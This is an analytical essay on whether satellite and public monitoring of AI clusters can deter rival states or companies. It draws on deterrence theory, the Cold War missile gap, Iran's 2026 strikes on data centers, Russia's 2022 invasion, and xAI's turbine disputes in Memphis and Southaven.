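Economists have asked a similar question about companies. In 1977 Michael Spence argued that an established company could keep competitors out of its market by building more capacity than it needed, because they would see that it could flood the market if they entered. In 1980 Avinash Dixit added that extra capacity deters a competitor only if, once the competitor has entered, using that capacity would be more profitable than cutting production to keep prices high.

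AI clusters meet Dixit's condition fairly well. Once a company has bought its chips, running them costs much less than buying them did, so it would rather cut its prices than leave them idle. Suppose a Vestan company must spend 10 to enter the market. Against a small Norlandic competitor it would earn 15, for a profit of 5. Against a competitor with a huge cluster and low prices it would earn 8, for a loss of 2, so it stays out.

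The deterrent is fragile, however. If demand doubles, the Vestan company earns 16 even against the huge cluster, and enters. If demand stays flat but Vesta's government pays a subsidy of 3 to have its own AI developer, the company also enters, with a profit of 1. Governments that regard AI as a matter of national security are likely to pay such subsidies. A lead in capacity is also short-lived. At the recent pace of growth, a cluster twice as large as any other would only match the new record seven months later.

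The largest American companies have clearly not deterred one another from building. Amazon, SpaceXAI, Oracle and Microsoft each own a site with more than 600 MW of IT power. Smaller companies may well have seen these sites and decided to rent compute or do something else. Plans dropped quietly leave little trace, so a list of finished clusters cannot show how many were never started.

### When the other side builds too

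The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of the opposite reaction in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). In a security dilemma, one state arms only to protect itself, another sees the arms as a threat and arms in turn, and both end up less safe. In *Cold War in Space*, Muszyński-Sulima (2023) gives the example of the American nuclear arsenal of the early Cold War, which Washington built for its own security but which plainly threatened Moscow.

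Jervis thought the security dilemma was worst when attackers had the advantage over defenders and when nobody could tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. AI clusters meet the second condition, because the same chips can serve a hospital or an army. Whether they meet the first depends on whether a short lead in AI could become decisive, which is what supporters and critics of MAIM disagree about.

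A small game shows why visibility matters here. The numbers are Norland's payoffs, and Vesta's are the mirror image.

| | Vesta holds back | Vesta builds |
|---|---|---|
| Norland holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Norland builds | 3 | 2 |

Norland gets 4 if both states hold back, 3 if it alone builds, 2 if both build, and 0 if it alone holds back. If Norland thinks Vesta will hold back with probability p, it expects 4p from holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from building. It should therefore hold back only if p is above two-thirds. If Norland sees Vesta clearing land for a giant cluster, p falls and Norland builds. If it can see that Vesta is building nothing, p rises and both may hold back.

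If building alone is worth 5 instead of 3, because the winner takes everything, Norland expects 2 + 3p from building, which is more than the 4p it expects from holding off, whatever p is. It will build even if it is certain that Vesta won't, so satellite monitoring can't deter it. Observation can calm a race only between states that would each rather hold off if the other does.

Officials use their rivals' progress to justify building, but they rarely cite a particular cluster. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) said that American energy capacity had stagnated since the 1970s while China rapidly built out its grid, and that American dominance in AI depended on changing this. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told China's Politburo that the country must recognize its gaps in AI and redouble its efforts. Both statements fit a security dilemma. But power lines and data centers also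 have customers, so a politician might want them anyway and cite a foreign rival to help justify them.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was building intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) much faster than the United States. The belief had some basis, since the Soviets had tested an ICBM and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957. Bird and Bird write in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the episode, that Washington responded by starting or speeding up about a dozen strategic weapons programs at once.

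In August 1960, American intelligence agencies could not positively identify a single operational Soviet launch site, according to the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*. They based their estimates partly on what they thought Soviet planners would want and Soviet factories could produce. This left room for disagreement, and the US Air Force's forecast for 1963 was more than three times as high as the Army's and Navy's. The Army's intelligence chief objected that much of the direct evidence was negative and that his colleagues overestimated Soviet strength by setting it aside.

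The table gives estimates of how many Soviet ICBM launchers were ready for use. The mid-1961 figures in the first three rows come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

| Who estimated, and when | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Main estimate, June 1961 | 50–100 | |
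| Main estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 (as of September) | 75–125 |
| Air Force, dissenting in September 1961 | About 50 | About 250 |
| Later estimate | | 105–120 (as of October 1963) |

Another document in the State Department collection shows that officials thought the June 1961 figure was probably too high before they formally replaced it. The big cut came in September, in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). By then, analysts had identified Soviet launch complexes for the first time and seen that they closely resembled installations at the test range. They believed they had good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. Many of the places they had suspected turned out to have none, and two of the five confirmed or possible complexes were in places they had not suspected. The upper figure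 of 25 allowed for a few sites they might have missed.

State Department records put the number of working launchers in October 1963 at 105 to 120, within the range most agencies had forecast two years earlier. The 1960 forecasts were too high by a factor of about two to six.

Corona, the first American spy satellite program, usually gets most of the credit for the cut to 10–25. Muszyński-Sulima writes that a single flight in August 1960 produced the cut a month later. But the State Department catalog dates the estimate to September 21, 1961, over a year after the flight, and the analysts also drew on new evidence about Soviet missile tests. Corona was certainly important, but censors have blacked out many of the passages about sources, so it is hard to say how much the satellites contributed on their own. Muszyński-Sulima reports that by 1962 the agencies had found only six ICBMs in the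 whole Soviet Union.

The correction made a preventive American strike on the Soviet Union less likely. Some American officers, including General Curtis LeMay, the head of Strategic Air Command, had favored attacking before the Soviet Union grew too strong. Muszyński-Sulima argues that Corona ended serious discussion of such a strike by showing that the United States was far ahead and could survive an attack and retaliate. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, satellite images of Eastern Europe also helped persuade President Kennedy's advisers that the Soviet bloc was not preparing for a major war.

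The new estimate did much less to reverse the American build-up. By 1964 the United States had more than 800 ICBMs, while the CIA was confident that the Soviets had no more than 197 missiles able to deliver nuclear weapons to American territory. Defense spending did fall as a share of the economy, and Bird and Bird say the estimate gave Washington a basis for organizing its weapons programs better. But factories were already producing missiles, and the programs that the scare had started continued after it ended. Likewise, a government that learns in 2027 that it overestimated its rival's clusters may already have half-built its own.

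Secrecy had also wasted an earlier chance to ease tensions. In 1956 the Air Force thought the Soviets had about 100 new long-range bombers, but photographs from American U-2 spy planes showed none at the main Soviet airfields. The flights were illegal, so President Eisenhower could not tell Congress where the information came from. Members doubted it and kept defense budgets high. Commercial satellites avoid this problem because anyone can buy the images and check them.

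After the correction, American officials knew that Khrushchev was bluffing when he encouraged the world to believe in a large Soviet missile force. In October 1961 the deputy secretary of defense, Roswell Gilpatric, said publicly that after a Soviet attack, American forces could hit back at least as hard as the Soviets could strike first. Some historians think this exposure helped push Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba the following year. He had plenty of shorter-range missiles to send. The analysts who cut the ICBM figure had also confirmed that about 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles were ready, most of them within range of Europe.

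A count of AI clusters could have similarly lopsided effects. Horinger has about 7 percent of the compute of Colossus 2, which may comfort an American who fears that China is ahead. A Chinese official looking at the same two photographs would have good reason to ask for more chips.

### Forces that are safer unseen

The missile gap suggests that more observation is better, at least for the observer. CSIS's *Advanced Situational Awareness and Implications for Integrated Deterrence* argues that more observation can also be dangerous. A nuclear state feels secure if it can retaliate after an attack, which usually depends on hiding some of its weapons, for example on submarines or mobile launchers. If a rival learns to track these weapons, the state may fear losing them all in a surprise attack. It could then plan to fire early in a crisis, build more weapons, or attack the rival's sensors.

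The CSIS paper gives the example of North Korea, which might treat any American surveillance aircraft in its airspace as a threat to its mobile nuclear missiles, whatever the crew was looking for. The paper raises the same objection to deterrence by detection, the drone plan that Mahnken and colleagues proposed for China and Russia. Drones patrolling for signs of an invasion might also find nuclear forces. China could not be sure that the drones had not found its nuclear forces, or that the Pentagon would ignore them if they had.

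The logic is sound, but the evidence for it is harder to interpret. CSIS treats the growth of China's nuclear arsenal and Russia's new missiles as partly a response to American surveillance, but both countries were also worried about American missile defenses and precision weapons. In 2018, for example, President Vladimir Putin blamed Russia's new weapons on the American withdrawal from the treaty limiting missile defenses. CSIS also accepts that monitoring can calm rivals by confirming that neither is preparing to attack.

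Counting a rival's weapons threatens it less than tracking them. The US-Soviet arms treaties of the 1970s limited the number of missile submarines but let them hide at sea. Satellites could count the submarines as shipyards built them, so each side knew roughly how many the other had without knowing where to attack them.

If Norland has only one big cluster and expects Vesta to sabotage it, Norland has a reason to rush its training run. A second cluster that Vesta could not find would let Norland take its time, and in this respect it resembles a hidden submarine. But a submarine keeps the peace by making it pointless to attack first, while a hidden cluster might produce the model Vesta fears, so secrecy would make Vesta more frightened even though Norland would be calmer.

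Vesta and Norland could try to copy the submarine arrangement by declaring how many chips each has and using location checks that reveal each chip's country but not its building. They could then compare their total capacity, though a limit on training runs would still need inspectors inside the buildings.

### Images that guide missiles

A state cannot hide a data center at sea. The photographs that show Vesta how many chillers Norland has installed also show where they are. Iran's war with the United States and Israel in 2026 gave some idea of how a state can use such images.

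In April the *Financial Times* reported, from leaked Iranian military documents, that Iran's Revolutionary Guard had secretly acquired a Chinese-built satellite called TEE-01B in late 2024. The Irish Times reprinted the investigation as *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases* (2026). The Guard agreed to pay about $36.6 million for the system. Its images have a resolution of about half a meter. The Guard's best previous satellite had a resolution of about five meters and could not identify aircraft. According to the documents, the new satellite photographed Saudi Arabia's Prince Sultan Air Base on March 13, 14 and 15. On March 14 President Trump confirmed that American planes there had been hit, and the *Financial Times* reported that five refueling aircraft were damaged.

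The images were taken when a military planner would want them, before the attack to choose the target and afterwards to check the damage. This does not prove that they guided the missiles, since Iran also had informants near American bases and access to Russian satellite images. Prothom Alo's *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases* (2026) reports that Beijing called the story untrue, and JNS's *Iran used Chinese satellite to target US bases* adds that Reuters could not independently verify it. Ifri (2026), a French research institute, cites a report that Emposat, the Chinese company said to run the satellite's ground stations, denied knowing about Iran's use of them.

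The American government has since acted on similar allegations. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese satellite firm used 16 Nvidia A800 GPUs to train military-spotting AI* (2026) reports that in May the State Department imposed sanctions on Chang Guang, a Chinese satellite company, and three other entities for giving the Guard images of American military assets. It also names Chang Guang as the seller of TEE-01B, whereas the *Financial Times* named Earth Eye. Ynet's *Iran obtained Chinese satellite images before deadly strike on US troops* (2026) reports that American officials said in September that Iran had obtained sharp images from Chinese sources before a missile attack on a base in Jordan killed three American soldiers. China denied involvement in that case too.

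Attacks on data centers in the same war are better established, because the owner confirmed the damage. In early March, Amazon said that drones had directly struck two of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates and that another had landed near a third, in Bahrain, and damaged it (Fortune, 2026). The damage knocked out banking, payment and delivery services in the region. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, writes that these were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centers in any conflict. Iran's Fars News Agency claimed that Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site because such centers supported enemy forces. Amazon would not comment on the claim. Drone attacks disrupted its Bahrain service again later in March, but the company did not specify the location or any damage (Arab News, *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted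 after drone attacks*, 2026).

These were commercial cloud sites, and nobody has shown that Iran attacked them to stop an AI training run or used TEE-01B to find them. Iran probably didn't need a spy satellite to find them because, unlike aircraft at an airfield, a data center stays in place for decades, and its address is often public. Sharp images would be more useful for choosing which part to hit. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said that destroying some of the chillers could take a whole site offline. Epoch AI counts those same chillers to estimate a site's power.

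Iran used a satellite image in a threat against a data center. On April 3, the Revolutionary Guard released a video that opened with a blurred satellite view of the desert around the Stargate data center in Abu Dhabi, then showed the site in sharp night-vision footage. The caption read, "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google." The Next Web (2026) reports that an Iranian officer threatened to destroy the data center if the United States carried out its threatened attacks on Iranian civilian infrastructure.

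The strikes on Amazon matter for MAIM because they show that a government will attack data centers in some circumstances. Iran was already at war, so the strikes are weak evidence that a government would start a war by attacking a data center. They may still change how owners build. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, suggested that data centers in the Middle East might need missile defenses, which Hendrycks and colleagues would prefer states not to use. Air-defense launchers beside Norland's cluster would protect it from drones, but would also make it harder for Vesta to carry out a threat against it. Vesta could not tell from a photograph which purpose Norland intended.

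## Judging whether monitoring has deterred anyone

Suppose Vesta's satellites photograph Norland for five years and never show a forbidden cluster. The satellites may have deterred Norland, as Vesta's defense minister tells parliament. But Norland may never have wanted the cluster, may have run out of money for it, or may have hidden it well. The photographs are consistent with all four explanations.

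### Evidence about something that did not happen

Successful deterrence leaves no event to study. In *Deterrence by Exposure?*, Teirilä (2024) examines the warnings that Western governments published before Russia invaded Ukraine, and points out that if the warnings had stopped the invasion, the public would have thought the intelligence was wrong. An agency that was very good at deterring attacks would therefore look like one that kept raising false alarms.

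Counting detected violations doesn't show whether monitoring deters anyone, because better monitoring also finds a larger share of violations. Suppose the owners of unwatched clusters commit ten violations a year and two are detected. If inspections cut the violations to five but detect four of them, the recorded number doubles even though monitoring is deterring the owners.

Comparing watched states with unwatched ones can also mislead, because the watched states aren't chosen at random. Governments watch the rivals they distrust, which makes monitoring look less effective than it is. But inspectors mostly visit states that agreed to let them in, and those states may have had little to hide, so inspections may look more effective than they are.

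There are also few states to study. If monitoring cut the share of states that cheat from 5 percent to 2 percent, that would be a great success. But to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, a researcher would need nearly 600 states with monitoring and as many without, and the world has only about 200 in total.

A single case followed closely can therefore be more informative than a count. The table shows how Vesta's evidence could get stronger.

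| What Vesta can show | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|
| Norland has built no forbidden cluster | Norland never wanted one, could not afford one, or hid it |
| Norland dropped a known plan soon after Vesta exposed it | Costs rose, chips ran short, or a new government took over |
| Norland dropped the plan and built nothing similar elsewhere | The same, except that Norland did not just move the work |
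| Private records show that Norland's leaders feared Vesta's response | The records may be incomplete, or officials may have written them to protect themselves |

Records of the last kind usually appear decades later, if at all. A regulator can get useful evidence sooner by planning for it. If it oversees 40 data centers, it could inspect 20 chosen at random for a year, then audit all 40 equally thoroughly for violations during that year. Random selection would prevent bias in which sites are inspected, and equal audits would keep the inspected sites from showing more violations just because they were watched more closely. With only 40 sites, though, comparing the two groups would reveal only a large effect.

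### Satellites and war since 1950

The best statistical evidence that observation restrains states concerns war. Early and Gartzke (2021), in *Spying from Space*, studied pairs of states from 1950 to 2010 and found that a pair was less likely to have a military dispute with many casualties if either state owned reconnaissance satellites. The effect was especially strong when both states owned them.

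Using wars as the outcome avoids one of the problems above, because a war with many deaths comes to light whether or not anyone has a satellite. The finding is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would seldom produce such a pattern, but the reduction may still be small.

States with spy satellites may be attacked less often simply because they are powerful. As an invented example, suppose strong states suffer one major attack per 1,000 years and weak states suffer four, whether or not they have satellites. If 80 percent of satellite owners are strong but only 20 percent of other states are, the owners will average 1.6 attacks per 1,000 years and the others 3.4. Satellites would then appear to prevent more than half of the attacks on their owners.

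Researchers deal with this by comparing states of similar power, which they call controlling for power. Early and Gartzke wrote in an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, that their result holds after they account for power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries, so the simplest version of the rival explanation fails.

More complicated versions could still be right. Statistical controls account only for differences that researchers have measured, and a state able to launch spy satellites probably differs from others in many ways. The United States, the Soviet Union and China, for example, all had nuclear weapons before they had spy satellites. Few governments owned such satellites by 2010, so the result depends heavily on the histories of a few states, even though it is drawn from many pairs of states.

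Even if satellites prevent wars, deterrence may not be the whole reason. Early and Gartzke also found fewer serious disputes when the potential aggressor owned the satellites, which the fear of being watched can't easily explain. In their Lowy Institute article, they suggest two other explanations. The first is reassurance, since a state that can see that no attack is coming has less reason to strike first. The second is that when everyone knows one side has an advantage, the weaker side may make concessions instead of fighting.

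Early and Gartzke think that when monitoring deters an attack, it does so by removing surprise. An attacker that can't surprise its victim is less likely to win, so it has less reason to attack. This is deterrence by denial, and it works only if the act needs secrecy to succeed.

The study measured attacks rather than arming, and the difference matters a great deal for AI. The United States and the Soviet Union watched each other from orbit for decades while both built thousands of nuclear weapons. Satellites could have made a surprise attack much less attractive without slowing the arms race. Building a training cluster is more like arming, because the cluster works just as well after someone has photographed it. The nearest AI equivalent to a surprise attack is a secret training run that rivals would interrupt if they knew about it, but satellites can't show them the run.

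### Russia's build-up in 2021 and 2022

In January 2022, as Russian troops gathered around Ukraine, Early and Gartzke applied their argument to the crisis in Good Authority, a political science publication. They wrote that Russia had lost any hope of surprise and would have to overwhelm Ukraine with a huge and expensive invasion. They suggested that the size of the task "could give Putin pause." They also cautioned that exposure does not always stop aggression, and Russia invaded about six weeks later.

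This was a demanding test, because the United States knew much of Russia's plan, and President Putin knew that it did. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a study published by the US Army War College, reports that American agencies noticed an unusual number of Russian troops near the border in April 2021. By mid-October, satellite images, intercepted messages and human sources had convinced President Biden's advisers that Russia meant to attack on several fronts that winter. The advisers could see Russia stockpiling munitions and food.

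In early November, Biden sent CIA director William Burns to Moscow. Burns spoke to Putin by telephone, described what the United States had seen and warned him of the consequences of an invasion. He returned believing that Putin had already made up his mind.

Western governments and Ukraine also published an unusual amount of what they knew. Riemer (2022), in *Intelligence and the War in Ukraine*, traces the sequence:

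- In November, Ukrainian military intelligence released a map of possible attack routes.
- In early December, *The Washington Post* reported an American assessment that Russia planned to use up to 175,000 soldiers.
- In January, the White House said Russia might stage a fake attack as a pretext for war, and Britain said Russia planned to install a puppet government in Kyiv.
- On February 13, an American official predicted that Putin would give the order on February 16.

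February 16 passed without an invasion, and Russia announced that it was withdrawing troops, but American and British intelligence soon contradicted this. Until Russia invaded on February 24, the absence of an attack was consistent with successful deterrence, a false alarm or a short delay.

After the invasion, Early and Gartzke argued in 360info that even a generally effective deterrent sometimes fails. They are right that one failure can't settle whether exposure deters. Suppose an analyst had thought exposure was equally likely to cut the chance of such an attack from 80 to 40 percent or to leave it at 80 percent. The invasion should lower the analyst's confidence that exposure works from 50 percent to 33 percent. Four such failures in a row would lower it to about 6 percent. Defenders of exposure therefore need to say in advance how often they expect it to work, since otherwise they could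 treat every failure as an exception.

Detection was close to certain, but Putin seems to have expected a response he could bear, which may help explain why he was not deterred. Jones reports that Putin counted on Europe's dependence on Russian energy, a change of government in Germany and an election in France to weaken any sanctions. Jones also notes that Russia had saved large financial reserves. Teirilä adds that a threat made on behalf of another country is harder to believe than a threat to defend oneself.

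Teirilä also suspects that Western officials assumed Putin weighed the downsides of war as they did. French military intelligence seems to have made this kind of mistake. It judged that an invasion would do Russia too much harm, so it expected Putin to choose another option.

Riemer argues that publishing the intelligence was itself a sign of weakness. A government preparing to fight for Ukraine would have guarded its sources, because it would need them in the war. On this view, Putin could have taken the disclosures as confirmation that the United States would not send troops. Riemer concludes that the West was apparently not trying to deter the invasion at all. That is hard to reconcile with Jones's later account, in which deterring Putin was one of Biden's two immediate goals. But the argument about weakness doesn't depend on what Biden wanted, and it applies to any government that publishes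 photographs of a rival's cluster because it has no better response.

Most of what outsiders know about Putin's reasoning comes from Western officials, not from Russian records. If the Kremlin's archives ever open, they may show that exposure changed the plan in ways outsiders missed.

Exposure may also change how a state attacks. Early and Gartzke note that in 2014 Russia sent soldiers without insignia into Ukraine, which let it surprise its opponents and gave other countries an excuse to ignore what it was doing. In 2021 it could not hide its much larger force, so it used the visible threat to demand concessions from NATO.

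### What the warning achieved

The disclosures did have other benefits, most clearly time to prepare, even for allies who doubted the warning. In mid-November 2021, Avril Haines, the US director of national intelligence, briefed NATO's ambassadors. According to Jones, French and German officials doubted that Russia would invade, and some intelligence chiefs dismissed the idea outright. After another month of briefings, the allies still disagreed about the forecast but agreed to start planning in case it was right.

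Riemer thinks the steady flow of information also helped the West unite quickly behind painful sanctions, because it had already made Russia's intentions plain. This is plausible, but an invasion on that scale would probably have brought severe sanctions anyway, and the warnings most likely just brought them sooner.

The benefits came with an economic cost for Ukraine. Its military intelligence agreed with the American forecast, but President Zelensky remained skeptical and worried about economic panic. Teirilä notes that investors did begin to withdraw before the attack. If Russia had then decided not to invade, it would still have damaged Ukraine's economy.

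Exposure may have had its strongest deterrent effect on Russia's covert plans. Riemer believes that revealing the staged pretext and the puppet government apparently led Russia to cancel or change them. This makes sense, because a fake attack is useless once the audience expects it, while publicity doesn't make a column of tanks any less effective. But nobody outside Russia knows whether those plans would have gone ahead without the exposure. Russia may not have given up such methods entirely. Teirilä mentions the shelling of a kindergarten a week before the war, which observers suspected was another false-flag operation.

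For AI, this suggests that exposure should discourage smuggling chips or falsifying a log of training runs more than it discourages building a large cluster, because only the first two depend on secrecy.

A government that publishes intelligence can also lose its source, as Harding warned in her reply to the drone proposal. The risk is smaller with satellites because, as Early and Gartzke point out in 360info, a satellite, unlike a human spy, can keep working after everyone knows it is there.

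### Thirty-five turbines in Memphis

Colossus 1, xAI's first data center in Memphis, may be the most closely watched AI cluster in the world. When xAI opened it in 2024, the local grid could not supply enough power, so the company brought in gas turbines on trailers. The turbines produce nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. Neighbors objected, and environmental groups began counting the turbines.

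In August 2024, one of these groups believed the site had 18 turbines, according to Data Center Dynamics. Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* (2024) reported that month that the turbines had no air permit. Officials said an exemption let them run for up to 364 days. Fortune (2025) quotes a lawyer for the environmental groups as responding that no such exemption exists for turbines and that, by June 2025, more than 364 days had passed anyway.

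In April 2025, campaigners flew over the site and photographed it. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* says the photographs showed 35 turbines with a combined capacity of 422 MW, about as much as a nearby public power plant. xAI had applied for a permit for only 15. Ordinary photographs can't show whether a turbine is running, but the center also had thermal images, which showed more than 30 in use, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*. The center asked the county health department to order xAI to stop using the turbines. One of the center's lawyers told Floodlight that the department never intervened.

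The number of turbines then fell. The table combines the counts for Memphis and Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line, where xAI later built a power plant for Colossus 2.

| Date | Turbines at Colossus 1, Memphis | Temporary turbines at Southaven |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18 | |
| April 2025 | 35 | |
| July 2025 | 24 | 18 (summer) |
| January 2026 | | 27 |
| May 2026 | 12 | 46 (state's count), 59 (satellite count) |
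| June 2026 | | 60 |
| July 2026 | | 69 |

In the Memphis column, monitoring appears to have succeeded. Photographs exposed the turbines, the public complained, and about two-thirds of them were removed. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, also gave notice in June 2025 that it might sue. On July 2 the health department issued a permit for 15 turbines and required them to have equipment to reduce nitrogen oxides, according to the Tri-State Defender.

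But before anyone photographed the turbines, xAI had planned to remove most of them. Daily Memphian reported in August 2024 that they were not meant to be permanent and that the site might soon draw its power from the grid. Before the April flights, xAI had also applied to keep 15 turbines permanently. When it began removing others, the Greater Memphis Chamber, a business group, linked the removals to a new substation. According to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Removes Gas Turbines From Memphis Data Center After Public Outcry*, the chamber said about half of the remaining turbines would run until a second substation was ready. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, which counted the last 12 in a satellite image from May 2026, also links the removals to the substations.

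The photographs certainly corrected the public record. They may also have hurried the removal of the extra turbines, since xAI had good reason to end the bad publicity, but without the company's internal messages, nobody can tell how much longer it would have kept them. The pressure didn't limit the computing inside the data center. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 grew from 200,000 to 276,000 H100 equivalents between March and July 2025, while the dispute was at its height.

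### The same company in Mississippi

Southaven is a useful comparison with Memphis because the company and many of its critics were the same. According to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*, a lawyer for the Southern Environmental Law Center said that the Memphis turbines vanished at about the time similar ones appeared in Southaven. Black fabric on the fence hid the plant from the road, but Floodlight obtained thermal footage from a drone. State officials, campaigners and satellite analysts all counted the turbines, and the number rose from 27 to 69 over six months.

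Someone who watched only Memphis would have reported a fall from 35 turbines to 12, but adding the May count in Memphis to the July count in Southaven gives 81. Anyone claiming that monitoring reduced an activity should therefore count all of the owner's sites, including those in other jurisdictions.

Cleanview reports that by May 2026, Colossus 1 in Memphis had about 300 MW of grid power, while Colossus 2 had none. xAI's critics were watching both sites, but the company removed turbines at Colossus 1 and added more at Colossus 2. This suggests that xAI removed the Memphis turbines mainly because the substations could supply grid power instead, rather than because the turbines had been photographed. The evidence is not conclusive, because the two sites also had different regulators and local politics.

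Mississippi's regulator knew about the turbines and allowed them because it held that portable equipment could run for up to a year without an air permit. The NAACP sued in April 2026, arguing that dozens of such machines working together are a single power plant and need a permit. The NAACP believed there were 33 turbines, and the state then put the number at 46. The state's count strengthened the complaint, but the outcome depended on how a court would interpret the law.

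The company had so much to gain by continuing that a modest fine would hardly affect its decision. Scientific American cites an estimate by Cleanview that AI data centers bring in $10 million to $12 million a year for each megawatt. At that rate, running 1,000 MW of capacity one year sooner would bring in at least $10 billion. Anthropic alone had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity at the two Colossus sites.

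In May the NAACP asked for an order to switch off the turbines, which would have been a much more serious threat to xAI. The company replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them. In June the US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that a shutdown would threaten national security. A shutdown would have been severe enough to deter xAI, but its severity also gave the federal government a reason to oppose it.

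On July 30, just before the first turbines reached the one-year limit, Mississippi signed an agreement that let 13 of them run until the end of 2026. The rest would be removed as permanent turbines came into service, and the newest could stay until July 2027. The state had approved 41 permanent turbines in March. The law therefore imposed some limits but let the company keep its power supply.

The Memphis permit shows how a rule can make a photograph more useful. When campaigners counted 35 turbines in April 2025, they first had to argue about whether an exemption applied. Once the permit set a limit of 15, anyone could compare that number with the turbines in a picture. Belanger (2025), in *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines*, reported the day after the permit that images showed 24. The two sides could still dispute the extra nine. In *Memphis health leaders grant air permit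 for xAI data center* (2025), the Southern Environmental Law Center complained that the county had ignored turbines the permit did not cover, and the NAACP (2025) joined an appeal two weeks later.

### Pauses in training

The turbine disputes are about pollution, and nobody involved was trying to limit AI. Direct evidence of deterrence would be a laboratory canceling or shrinking a training run because outsiders had observed its cluster. xAI did not do this at either site. It moved training of its Grok models to Colossus 2, where the number of turbines was growing.

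AI laboratories paused some of their training in 2026 after incidents with their models, not because someone had observed their clusters. The pauses are good evidence that a laboratory will sometimes stop work it could have continued. To credit outside monitoring for such a pause, an analyst would need to show that the laboratory feared what observers would do about its cluster, and that the incident alone would not have caused the pause.

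Outside observers would also have trouble confirming a pause, because a cluster looks the same from above whether its chips are training a model or serving customers.
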